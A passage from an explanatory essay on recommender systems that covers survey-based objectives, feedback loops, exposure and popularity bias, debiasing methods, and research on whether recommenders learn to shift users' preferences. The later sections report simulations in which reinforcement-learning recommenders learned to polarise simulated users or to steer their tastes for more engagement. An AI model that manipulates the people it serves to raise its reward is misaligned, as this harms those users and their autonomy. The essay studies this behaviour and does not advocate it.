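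Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to hold everything outside the target constant, so that any gain in the target is a real gain, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of what to hold constant. The other is to keep updating the target so that it covers whatever would currently add the most value for the attention it uses. In the table, that means maximising revenue and engagement quality until the midway row and then stopping. This second method works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The need for restraint is why *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises.

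YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time to surveys look like the second method. But someone has to notice that an omitted good is falling before adding it to the target, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure. They also assume that the designer cares equally about all four goods, which is a favourable assumption to make about a company that earns its money from one of them.

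### Whether surveys solve the problem

Asking people what they value and training the ranking on their answers does help. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking and that doing so can make users more likely to return. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a ranker trained partly on questionnaires, on 5.1% of a short-video platform's traffic. More users said they were satisfied, fewer said they were dissatisfied, and retention improved. However, a week is short, and a ranker trained on questionnaires should be expected to improve the answers.

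Few people answer YouTube's surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. YouTube follows good practice by checking its predictions against survey answers kept out of training, but those answers also come only from people willing to fill in a survey. The check therefore can't show whether the model is right about someone who always closes the survey, or who was too annoyed to stay on the site.

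For everyone else, the model has to predict satisfaction from other data, so it can pick up biases in past behaviour. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction that YouTube has applied to several scores that predict satisfaction. The correction adjusts the scores according to how often and how recently a person has watched similar material. Viewers then spent a larger share of their time on content that was new to them, and total watch time did not fall. This suggests that the uncorrected scores had overrated familiar material.

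Even an honest survey answer covers only what the viewer can judge. A viewer can say whether a concert was enjoyable, but someone who has just watched a video about a miracle cure usually can't say whether the cure works. YouTube acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a person who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. A rating given straight after a video also can't reflect whether its financial advice lost money a year later. And a viewer might give four stars to each of thirty clips and still regret the evening as a whole, which the survey didn't ask about.

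Some harms fall on people who never see the survey. A video that mocks a private individual may delight everyone who watches it, and a false claim about vaccines may please a parent whose child then infects another. Milli and colleagues' third feed shows the same problem on a small scale, since it spared readers hostility towards their own side but not towards their opponents. More surveys of viewers, even accurate ones, would not fix this, because the people harmed are not the ones who answer them. YouTube accepts that satisfaction can't be the only test, and it demotes some videos whatever their predicted ratings.

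## How training on its own results narrows what a recommender shows

Dev watching the jazz concert on the homepage was one pass through the feedback loop, which runs continually on a large platform. The model chooses videos, the platform logs the responses, and engineers retrain the model on the longer log, so the new version shows more of whatever drew responses last time.

A recommender trained on its own results can narrow what it shows even if users like everything they see. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two film fans. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender starts both of them on drama. Both rate it highly, so they get more drama and rate that highly too. After many rounds, the two appear to have the same taste, because the log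 has no ratings from either of them for horror or science fiction.

### What the log leaves out

The missing horror films are an example of exposure bias. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that people can interact only with what the system shows them, so if the log records no interaction with an item, the person may not have been interested or may never have had the chance to choose it. Training often fails to distinguish between these cases. YouTube's 2016 design compared each watched video with thousands of others, most of which the viewer had probably never been shown.

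A recommender's errors in estimating click rates can also become permanent, and those that do are mostly underestimates. If a new video that 20% of viewers would click on is shown to five people, the chance that none of them clicks is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A recommender that went only by observed click rates would then score the video at zero and stop showing it, so it would never collect the data needed to correct the score. If all five viewers click instead, the recommender keeps showing the video, and the overestimate is corrected as the observed click rate falls towards 20%.

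Position bias, the effect of screen position on clicks that YouTube's side network corrects for, adds to the problem. One simulation described below multiplies a user's interest in the nth item by n to the power −0.8 to match observed click rates, so the tenth item gets 16% of the weight of the first. Without a correction, the new model will overestimate the appeal of a video that the old model placed first.

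Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' interest in them justifies. It starts with skewed data, because a few items get most of the views. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey, describes how the feedback loop worsens this skew, as unbalanced data lead to unbalanced recommendations and then to unbalanced viewing. According to the survey, people also tend to copy the majority, which can increase the imbalance further.

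### Two equally good videos

Luck can have a large effect on which videos a recommender shows. In a small example, two new videos are equally good, so a viewer shown either one is as likely to click on it as on the other. The first happens to have 2 clicks and the second has 1. The recommender shows one video at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to its past clicks.

The next click goes to the first video with probability 2/3, which would make the score 3 to 1, and to the second with probability 1/3, which would make it 2 to 2. Multiplying such probabilities along every possible path gives the chance that the first video wins k of the next n clicks:

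P(k) = 2(k + 1) / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

Of the next two clicks, the first video gets neither with probability 1/6, one with probability 1/3 and both with probability 1/2. As clicks accumulate, its share of all clicks settles at a random value x between 0 and 1. This value follows the Beta(2,1) distribution, which has probability density 2x and an average of 2/3. The second video ends up ahead if x is below 1/2, which has probability 1/4, the area under the line 2x from 0 to 1/2.

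Although the videos are equally good, the first has only a 10% chance of ending up with between 45% and 55% of all clicks, and a 19% chance of getting more than 90%. Other rules for choosing what to show give very different results.

| Rule | First video's long-run share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Show each video half the time | 50% |
| Show videos in proportion to past clicks | Random, 67% on average |
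| Always show the video with more clicks | 100% |

If the recommender always shows the leader, the second video never recovers, even if it would draw more clicks per showing, because nobody sees it again. Under the proportional rule it can recover, but mainly at the start. If the score had been 200 to 100, the first video's final share would be between about 61% and 72% in 95% of cases, and the second would have almost no chance of catching up. But if the second video drew more clicks per showing, the proportional rule would eventually put it ahead, though that could take a very long time.

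Popularity can therefore reflect early luck. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated social network with 1,000 users, who picked posts from their feeds at random, so no post was better than any other. When the feed ranked posts by popularity, early reactions predicted later exposure almost perfectly. When it used collaborative filtering, early reactions didn't predict later exposure at all, and nearly every post stayed in circulation. The second result may be partly because users who picked at random had no shared tastes for collaborative filtering to find.

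### Simulations of the loop

Platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on them, so most research on the loop uses simulated users. In Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), each simulated community had 100 users, who chose one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. The researchers had invented the users, so they knew how much each one would really enjoy each item. They compared six recommenders, including a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by true enjoyment. In one version, they trained each recommender once, halfway through. In the other, they retrained it in every round after the tenth. (The toolkit *T-RECS* (2021) reproduces both versions, because the contrast helps to isolate the effect of the loop.)

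Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If Dev and Ana have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or one third. Some overlap is good, since two tennis fans should see many of the same matches, so they compared each result with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

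After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike than the ideal, then drifted back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without any matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

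Krauth and colleagues later ran a version of the same simulation and added a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items, so its training data contained no feedback loop. This recommender made users more alike than the one that learned from its own results did. In a second simulation, based on real film ratings, the loop did make users more alike. Some of the effect that Chaney and colleagues attributed to the loop may therefore come from the type of model or the amount of data.

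*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) studied popularity bias in a simulation, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender made a list for every user, and the simulation added a choice from each list to the data and retrained the recommender. The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three methods tested, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list fell.

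They also explain the rise with a short calculation. If the data contain D ratings, and the system adds K more for films whose average popularity is θ higher than the average in the data, the new average is higher by:

K × θ / (D + K)

With 1,000 ratings, 100 additions and a θ of 10, the average popularity rises by about 0.9, and the next round starts from that higher average. This calculation assumes that recommended films are always more popular than the average in the data, so it explains how a bias accumulates but not why it exists.

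Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, so the original average mostly reflected their tastes. Over the 20 rounds, women's recorded tastes in film genres moved towards that average and changed more than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the records changed, not what women actually like. The simulated users picked films only by their place in the list, so a woman who disliked war films could not turn one down. Real users would probably slow the drift by ignoring bad recommendations.

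*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) made the stronger assumption that clicking changes what a person wants. It simulated five recommenders, each showing one user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. For about half the items, a click slightly raised the user's interest and a showing without a click lowered it. For the rest, the effects were reversed. Four of the recommenders soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks, but the fifth, which chose items at random, did not.

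Two of the four recommenders were designed to explore, sometimes showing items whose appeal to the user was uncertain. Exploration slowed the narrowing but didn't stop it while the catalogue stayed fixed. When new items arrived fast enough, both recommenders stopped narrowing. YouTube's catalogue keeps growing, so the fixed-catalogue results are a poor guide to it. However, a recommender that was given the user's exact interests, and therefore never explored, still narrowed with a growing catalogue.

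"Narrowing" can mean several things, which don't always happen together. Imagine three people who each watch only videos about a different hobby, until a recommender adds the same hit song to all their feeds. Each person now sees more variety, but their viewing is more alike and the song takes up a large share of it. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found roughly this pattern in online shopping. They took five years of Amazon purchases by 2,191 people, used the first six months to set up the simulation, then simulated two years of shopping with seven recommenders that retrained every month. They also varied how often shoppers followed a recommendation.

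The more often shoppers followed recommendations, the more evenly each person's purchases were spread across products. With most of the seven recommenders, however, total sales became more concentrated. The effect on similarity between shoppers depended on the model. When shoppers always followed recommendations, LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, increased similarity by up to 110%. It recommended only the 20 most popular products. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven, reduced similarity by up to 33% and left sales about as concentrated as without recommendations.

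All these results depend partly on the rules for simulated users. Chaney and colleagues fixed users' tastes in advance, Jiang and colleagues let tastes change with every showing, and Barlacchi and colleagues left out prices and brand loyalty. None of the simulations includes creators who change what they make in response to the recommender. Simulations can show that a feedback loop can narrow what people see, and how, but not how much narrowing happens on YouTube.

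### Measurements on live platforms

Some evidence from real users supports the retail simulation. In an online shop experiment cited by Barlacchi and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar found that collaborative filtering increased the variety of each person's purchases but reduced variety across all customers. On YouTube, by contrast, the change to PLUM spread recommendations over many more videos, although PLUM also learns from past clicks.

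*Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble* (Sukiennik, Gao and Li, 2024) followed 400,000 users who had joined a large Chinese short-video platform on the same day, tracking them for a year. The platform sorts its videos into 58 broad categories, with second-level categories beneath them. Users watched fewer broad categories towards the end of the year, but the variety of second-level categories did not fall. A user who started with games, films and music might end the year watching mostly games, but more kinds of game.

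This could mean the recommender narrowed people's viewing, or that it took a few months to learn what they liked. We can't tell which from the data, because there was no comparison group with a different feed. The data also leave out videos people skipped immediately, so they show what people watched rather than everything the platform offered. Someone who watches fewer videos in a week will also usually see fewer categories, whatever the recommender does.

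Automated accounts avoid some of these problems, because researchers choose each account's interests. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 of them in the United States in the summer of 2024, for about a week each. They used a language model to check whether each video's description and hashtags matched the account's interest. If they did, the account liked the video, rewatched it and followed its creator. Otherwise it moved on after 5–10% of the video. Altogether the accounts went through 128,148 videos.

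| Account's interest | Average number of videos before amplification began | Matching share of all videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Gaming and food | 93 | 67% |

One baseline was how often a topic appeared for accounts that didn't favour it. In five of the gaming accounts, food made up 2–4% of videos, so the food accounts were shown it more than ten times as often. Accounts that responded the same way to both topics were eventually shown about 49% gaming and 18% food, a result that resembles the example of the film fans who saw only drama. Baumann and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the imbalance, such as a larger supply of gaming videos or gaming being easier to recognise.

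Even at its most focused, about a third of the feed stayed off-topic, so TikTok either kept exploring or had other reasons to mix in different material. Accounts that saw more matching videos saw fewer new hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. Part of this relationship is almost automatic, since videos on the same topic share hashtags. The matching videos also had fewer likes than the rest, so in this case the feed narrowed in topic while moving away from the most popular videos, which is the opposite of what popularity bias would produce.

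These accounts sent much stronger signals than people do. Few viewers like, rewatch and follow every time they see a cooking video, so a person's feed would probably adapt more slowly. The study covered only two topics, both harmless, and TikTok's bot detection removed the no-interest accounts that would have provided a neutral baseline. The study also doesn't show what happens when a platform retrains its model. An account's history is an input to the model, so a feed can change after 66 videos even if the model stays the same. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that results from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date, so the exact percentages describe TikTok in mid-2024.

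### Random exploration

The most direct way to fill gaps in the log is to show some videos at random. A recommender that showed only random videos would have no feedback loop, but it would be useless. Using a small share of showings for random videos covers little of a huge catalogue. If YouTube set aside a billion showings a day for this, it would need 29 days to show each of its 29 billion videos once. In practice, a platform has to explore among videos that already look plausible, which helps a promising new video more than one the model has wrongly scored low.

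Smarter methods explore the videos whose click rates are most uncertain. One, called the upper confidence bound, ranks each video by its observed click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of showings, so a video with 25 showings gets twice the bonus of one with 100. The bonus also grows slowly over time, so the system eventually returns to videos it has stopped showing.

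Like the two-video example, Thompson sampling uses Beta distributions. For a video with c clicks and m showings without a click, it draws a random number from Beta(c + 1, m + 1), then shows the videos with the highest draws. After 20 clicks in 100 showings, the draws stay close to 0.2. After no clicks in five showings, they average 0.14 but exceed 0.2 about a quarter of the time, so the unlucky video from earlier would often be shown again.

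Exploration gives viewers some worse recommendations now in return for better ones later. It also means that some viewers will be the first to see uploads the platform knows little about, and a few of those uploads will be harmful.

### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Inverse-propensity weighting changes how the system learns from its log. The propensity p is the probability that the system would show a particular video to a particular user. Each recorded response counts 1/p times, so unlikely showings count for more. To estimate the share of N viewers who would click if all of them saw a video, the formula is:

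estimate = (1/N) × Σᵢ (clickᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum is over the viewers who saw the video, and clickᵢ is 1 if viewer i clicked and 0 otherwise. Suppose a video of a jazz concert appeals to half of tennis fans and a tenth of other viewers, and the recommender mostly shows it to tennis fans.

| Group | Viewers | p | Showings | Clicks | Clicks ÷ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis fans | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 45 | 50 |
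| Others | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | | 100 | 46 | 60 |

The raw click rate is 46%. The weighted estimate is 60/200, or 30%, which is the correct figure for the whole group. When training a model, engineers weight each example by 1/p in the same way.

Weighting makes the estimates unstable. If p for the other viewers were 0.01, about one of them would see the concert. The estimate would then be 25% if that person didn't click and 75% if they did. Weighting is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. Every propensity must also be above zero, a condition called positivity. A ranker that always shows its top choices gives everything else a propensity of zero, and weighting can't recover responses to items that were never shown. Weighting therefore needs some randomness in what the system shows.

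### The causal method

Krauth and colleagues try to remove the loop's effect from the training data using causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone intervened. An ordinary log gives P(R | A), the probability of response R among users who received recommendation A. But the system chose those users because it predicted they would respond well. The researchers want P(R | do(A)), the probability of R if someone forced the system to make recommendation A regardless of its prediction.

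To correct for the feedback loop, an analyst normally has to account for everything that affected both the recommendation and the user's response. Krauth and colleagues point out that the loop passes only through the model's estimates of users' preferences, which the platform already has. It is therefore enough to weight each response by one divided by the probability that the model would make that recommendation, given its estimates at the time.

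Plain weighting fails if a platform never shows a user the same video twice, because the propensity drops to zero after the first showing. Krauth and colleagues solve this by reusing the earlier response. For a system that makes one recommendation at a time, the weight at step t on a response from step s is:

W = M/(M − s) × [(t − s) + (M − t)/(M − s + 1) × 1/p]

M is the number of possible pairs of a user and a video, and p is the probability that the model would choose this pair at step s. The term t − s makes up for the later steps at which the pair could not appear again. With ten possible pairs, the first response has these weights at step 4:

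| p | Weight W |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 (a random choice) | 10 |
| 0.05 | 16.7 |

If recommendations were purely random, every response would have a weight of 10. The method gives less weight than that to responses to the items the model recommends most often, and more to responses to the rest.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method reduced the average squared error of predictions from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. In other tests, a model trained on random data usually still did better. The method also reduced similarity between users in the world where the loop had increased it. In Chaney's world, where the loop had not increased similarity, the method made users more alike, as random data had done.

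The correction assumes that a user's response to a given video stays the same over time. That assumption fails if the recommender changes people's tastes, although Krauth and colleagues suggest handling this with a model that varies with time. The correction also assumes that recommending a video to one person doesn't affect how others respond at that moment, and that every user had some chance of being shown every video at some point. That last condition is hard to meet with billions of videos. Calculating p would also be difficult on YouTube, where a video must be selected by one of several candidate generators and then by a ranker.

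Few corrections have been tested realistically. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction over repeated rounds of retraining or on live users. Testing over repeated rounds matters because some corrections work at first but stop working after several rounds. The live tests mostly measured performance, such as click rates, so they provide little evidence about whether exposure became fairer.

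De Pasquale and colleagues note that even perfectly accurate predictions concentrate exposure, because a list has only one top place. If one jazz concert scores 0.51 for every tennis fan and another scores 0.50, the first always goes on top. To put the second on top some of the time, the platform has to accept a slightly lower predicted score.

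## Whether recommenders learn to change their users

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, clicks changed what users wanted as a side effect. Stuart Russell made a stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), that a system that maximises clicks can get more clicks by making its users more predictable, so training may teach it to do so. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarises the worry as a recommender that picks items partly for their long-term influence on the user. A change that a recommender causes in what a user wants is called a preference shift.

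A recommender can get more views from a predictable user than from an unpredictable one, even if both like the same number of videos. Suppose half of a site's videos are about tennis and half are about cooking. One viewer would watch every tennis video and no cooking videos, while another would watch half of each. If the recommender shows the first viewer only tennis, every recommendation succeeds. It can't predict which tennis or cooking videos the second viewer would watch, so only about half of its recommendations to that viewer succeed. It would therefore get more views if the second viewer's tastes became more like the first's.

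Shifting a user's preferences can also increase a recommender's reward by making the user watch for longer. For example, a recommender might choose between two videos today, one of which would change what the user wants tomorrow.

| Video shown today | Minutes today | Minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose option A leads to 5 minutes of viewing today and 5 tomorrow, while option B leads to 4 today and 8 tomorrow. A system that counts only today's viewing picks A, and one that counts both days equally picks B. Many systems that count later behaviour discount it, multiplying tomorrow's minutes by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A is then worth 5 + 5γ and B is worth 4 + 8γ, so the system picks B whenever γ is above 1/3.

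The argument depends on three premises. First, the system's objective must count later behaviour, or the system picks A. Second, its choices must change users' tastes. If they don't, B earns 4 + 5 = 9 minutes and A is better. Third, training must be able to pick up the effect, which it can't do if the log never includes B or if nothing connects tomorrow's viewing to today's choice.

### Simulated users who become easier to please

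The usual way to make a system value later behaviour is reinforcement learning, which trains it to choose actions that maximise its total reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that such a recommender exploits "user tampering" if its influence on users' preferences changes what it learns to recommend. They compare it with the recommender that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two would ever choose differently in the same situation, the real one exploits tampering. In the two-day example, training without that effect leads to A, so choosing B counts as exploiting tampering.

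They tested the idea on a simulated news service that made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, "strong left", started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They assumed that showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. They based this on studies in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

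Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user if nothing changed. It might instead take eight right-wing articles (an invented figure) to push the user to the limit. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 recommendations would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The recommender learned much the same strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles from the user's own side. It did this with four of the five users, but could not polarise the fifth, a centrist. It also did this with users it had not been trained on.

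A crude alternative earned a similar reward by recommending at random for ten rounds and then recommending only the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. The similar rewards also mean that tampering added little, although the random rounds would have polarised some users by accident too.

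In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders that look ahead with ones that don't. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started every user near 130 degrees. Users gradually moved towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Their choices were less random near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes.

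The researchers scored the items that users chose against the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained a version of the recommender that was rewarded for doing well on all three scores.

| Tastes used to judge the chosen items | Short-sighted | Looks ahead | Looks ahead, rewarded on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
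| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by about 31%, but users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. Engagement figures alone would have shown only the increase. The third recommender produced somewhat less engagement but kept users' tastes much closer to where they began.

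A platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices. The network could simulate how people would change under a recommender before anyone deployed it. They trained recommenders entirely on these simulated people and tested them on the original ones. The three scores added up to 15.5 for the version rewarded on all three and 3.4 for the version rewarded only on engagement.

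Both studies assumed that recommendations change users' tastes, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where a system that looks ahead would act on its incentive to change them. The studies show that a system can discover such an effect through training when it exists, but not whether real viewers respond this way.

### Preference shifts without looking ahead

A recommender can also change tastes without any incentive to do so. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies this in matrix factorisation, the method that YouTube's 2016 design replaced. The paper assumes that people drift slightly towards what they already like, so a user is a little more likely to enjoy a high-scoring item than the system predicts, and a little less likely to enjoy a low-scoring one. Each time the system corrects its prediction, the user drifts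 further.

If taste has only one dimension, the user's vector u is a single number, and each round of this cycle amounts to:

new u = (1 + c) × old u

The number c is always positive but changes from round to round. If it stayed at 0.1, a user who started at 0.5 would pass 1 after eight rounds, and one who started at −0.5 would pass −1. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, with more dimensions, the user's vector gets longer in every round if the items vary in every dimension. The only exception is a user with no preferences at all, whose vector stays at zero.

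In a simulation with 100,000 items, the recommender showed more and more of a rare type of problematic content to users who began with some interest in it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Milder items that resembled this content led users towards it. The system was trained only to predict the next response, so its training did not reward it for changing users' interests.

The same paper reports a live experiment at Facebook. The researchers selected users if more than 25% of the videos they were shown over a week contained borderline nudity. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

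This is evidence that showing people less of something they have been watching can increase engagement. The researchers measured exposure and interactions, so the result doesn't show that the recommender had changed anyone's tastes. If anything, it counts slightly against the idea that Facebook's system had learned to steer these users in a way that increased engagement, since disrupting that steering should have reduced engagement.

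### How far deployed systems look ahead

By 2019, YouTube had run live experiments with a recommender that chose among millions of videos and was trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its engineers had also tested a way to add estimates of long-term value to an existing recommender that optimised for immediate responses. So the premise that a recommender optimises for users' later behaviour held on the largest video platform, at least in tests.

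REINFORCE adjusts the system after each recommendation by an amount proportional to:

w × R × ∇ log π(video | history)

π is the probability that the system recommends the video to a user with that history, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest. R is the total reward from that moment on, with later rewards discounted. In the two-day example, R is larger for B. The weight w is the new system's probability of making the recommendation divided by the old system's. Much like inverse-propensity weighting, it corrects for learning from the old system's log.

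This correction also makes it easier for a recommender to learn that shifting users' preferences increases its reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a YouTube simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system mostly showed the lowest-scoring items. Without the correction, the new system ended up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system had shown it, so it favoured items with middling scores. With the correction, it found the best item. By the same rule, if an old system had shown video A nine times out of ten, an uncorrected learner would end up choosing video B only about 12% of the time, while a corrected one would settle on B.

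*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that YouTube's version corrected for the current recommendation but not for the ones that followed. Its estimate of B's value therefore depended on what happened after the old system resumed choosing recommendations. If the old system did not recommend videos that suited the new taste, the log would not contain the eight minutes that make B worthwhile.

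Kuaishou's OneRec looks ahead less than its training method might suggest. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that generates a whole "session", the 5 to 10 short videos the app loads at once. Training began with sessions that had gone well, for example because the user watched at least five of the videos or liked or shared some. The model then generated several sessions for each user, and a separate reward model scored them. Further training made the best-scoring sessions more likely and the worst less likely. On Kuaishou's main feed, OneRec increased watch time by 1.6%.

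A session of ten short videos leaves little time for a user to develop a taste and for the recommender to gain reward from it. Matveev and colleagues say that OneRec's later reinforcement learning aligns the model with its reward model and doesn't optimise long-term reward. If the reward model predicts only the user's response to the current batch, training on its scores doesn't favour videos that would increase reward only later, after a taste has formed.

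Papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how common reinforcement learning is in recommenders. De Pasquale and colleagues call it largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues call it standard practice as the last training stage for models that generate semantic IDs. They list systems from Taobao, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou, though not all of them are deployed.

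The two papers partly describe different things. De Pasquale and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning alongside efforts to improve long-term outcomes such as retention. In the common method that Chen and colleagues study, the model proposes several items and receives a reward if one of them matches the next item in the user's log. This method uses reinforcement learning algorithms, but its target is only one step ahead. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it uses reinforcement learning even if its system isn't optimised for users' behaviour beyond the next step.

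Some researchers want a longer horizon. Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, trained a music recommender to maximise reward over a whole listening session. Each liked track earned one point and each track played to the end earned a tenth of a point, with a discount factor of 0.9 per track. With that discount factor, B would beat A by 11.2 to 9.5 in the two-day example. They also built a model of how listeners respond and used it to choose the track with the highest predicted long-term reward. Carroll and colleagues used a similar model to detect preference shifts, but nothing in Matveev and colleagues' method discourages such shifts. They tested it only on recorded data, so it affected no listeners.

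### Choosing between models by retention

Most rankers predict short-term outcomes, such as whether a user will click on a video, finish it or like it. Such a ranker picks A, which is a good reason to doubt that Russell's mechanism operates inside most deployed models. But companies also choose between models, and they may base that choice on how much people use the app over the following weeks.

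Suppose engineers test two versions of a ranker, neither of which looks ahead. Because of a small difference in settings, one tends to show videos like A and the other videos like B. After two days, users of the first have watched for 10 minutes each and users of the second for 12, so the company keeps the second. This selection rewarded changing users' tastes, even though nobody intended to change them and neither model had an incentive to.

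Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what people want or by changing who stays. If a viewer with unusual tastes gives up on the site, predictions improve on average even though the other viewers' tastes haven't changed. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't.

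One of their experiments was a simple game in which a program's reward depended on its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point now and adds one point to the next round, so it resembles video B. A program trained only on its current reward should always defect, and simple learners almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was trained only on its current reward. Those that had cooperated in the previous round scored better, so they were more likely to be copied.

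Even without selection, Q-learning, which Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also used, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with the weight on future reward set to zero. Setting that weight to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will act as if it ignores the future. Q-learning tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it often received the reward for having cooperated just before.

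Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained to predict clicks. They assumed that the top article increases readers' interest in its topic, and that readers who like it return more often. With 20 recommenders and a round of selection every ten steps, predictions became accurate sooner than without selection, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those under selection caused larger shifts than equally accurate ones without it. The assumptions guaranteed some shift, so the finding is that selection increased it.

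Some of the same conditions exist in company practice. Chen and colleagues report that Kuaishou compared versions of OneRec by how long people stayed in the app. Showing the model's own top choices increased time in the app by 0.01%, and using a reward model to choose among its candidates increased it by 0.54%. Time in the app reflects more than the response to one video, but a version can also increase it just by recommending better videos.

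Selection inside a company is probably much weaker than in the simulations. Larger groups and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely in the game, but engineers compare only a few versions over days or weeks. A test also can't favour a preference shift whose benefits appear only after the test ends. Automation, such as YouTube's Gemini agents, could strengthen selection by increasing the number of versions tested.

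One possible defence is to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each one's investment go to the next. This removed most of the cooperation in the game but worked poorly in the news simulation. A platform could imitate it by moving users between versions during a test, but it could then no longer tell which version kept people coming back for good reasons.

### What has been shown on live platforms

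None of these studies shows a live recommender that has learned to change its users' tastes because doing so helps it meet its objective. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The Facebook experiment tested demotion, and OneRec's live results concern viewing time.

Showing that a recommender has learned to change its users would take more than evidence that their tastes changed. Randomised experiments can test whether a feed alters political attitudes, but the feed might alter them by accident. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, researchers would also need to show that the system would have recommended something else if its choices had no effect on tastes. A platform could approximate this test by training two versions on the same data, one that counts later viewing and one that doesn't, and surveying each version's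 users about their interests before and after. Outsiders can't run this experiment, because they can't retrain the model.

### Which preference shifts are illegitimate

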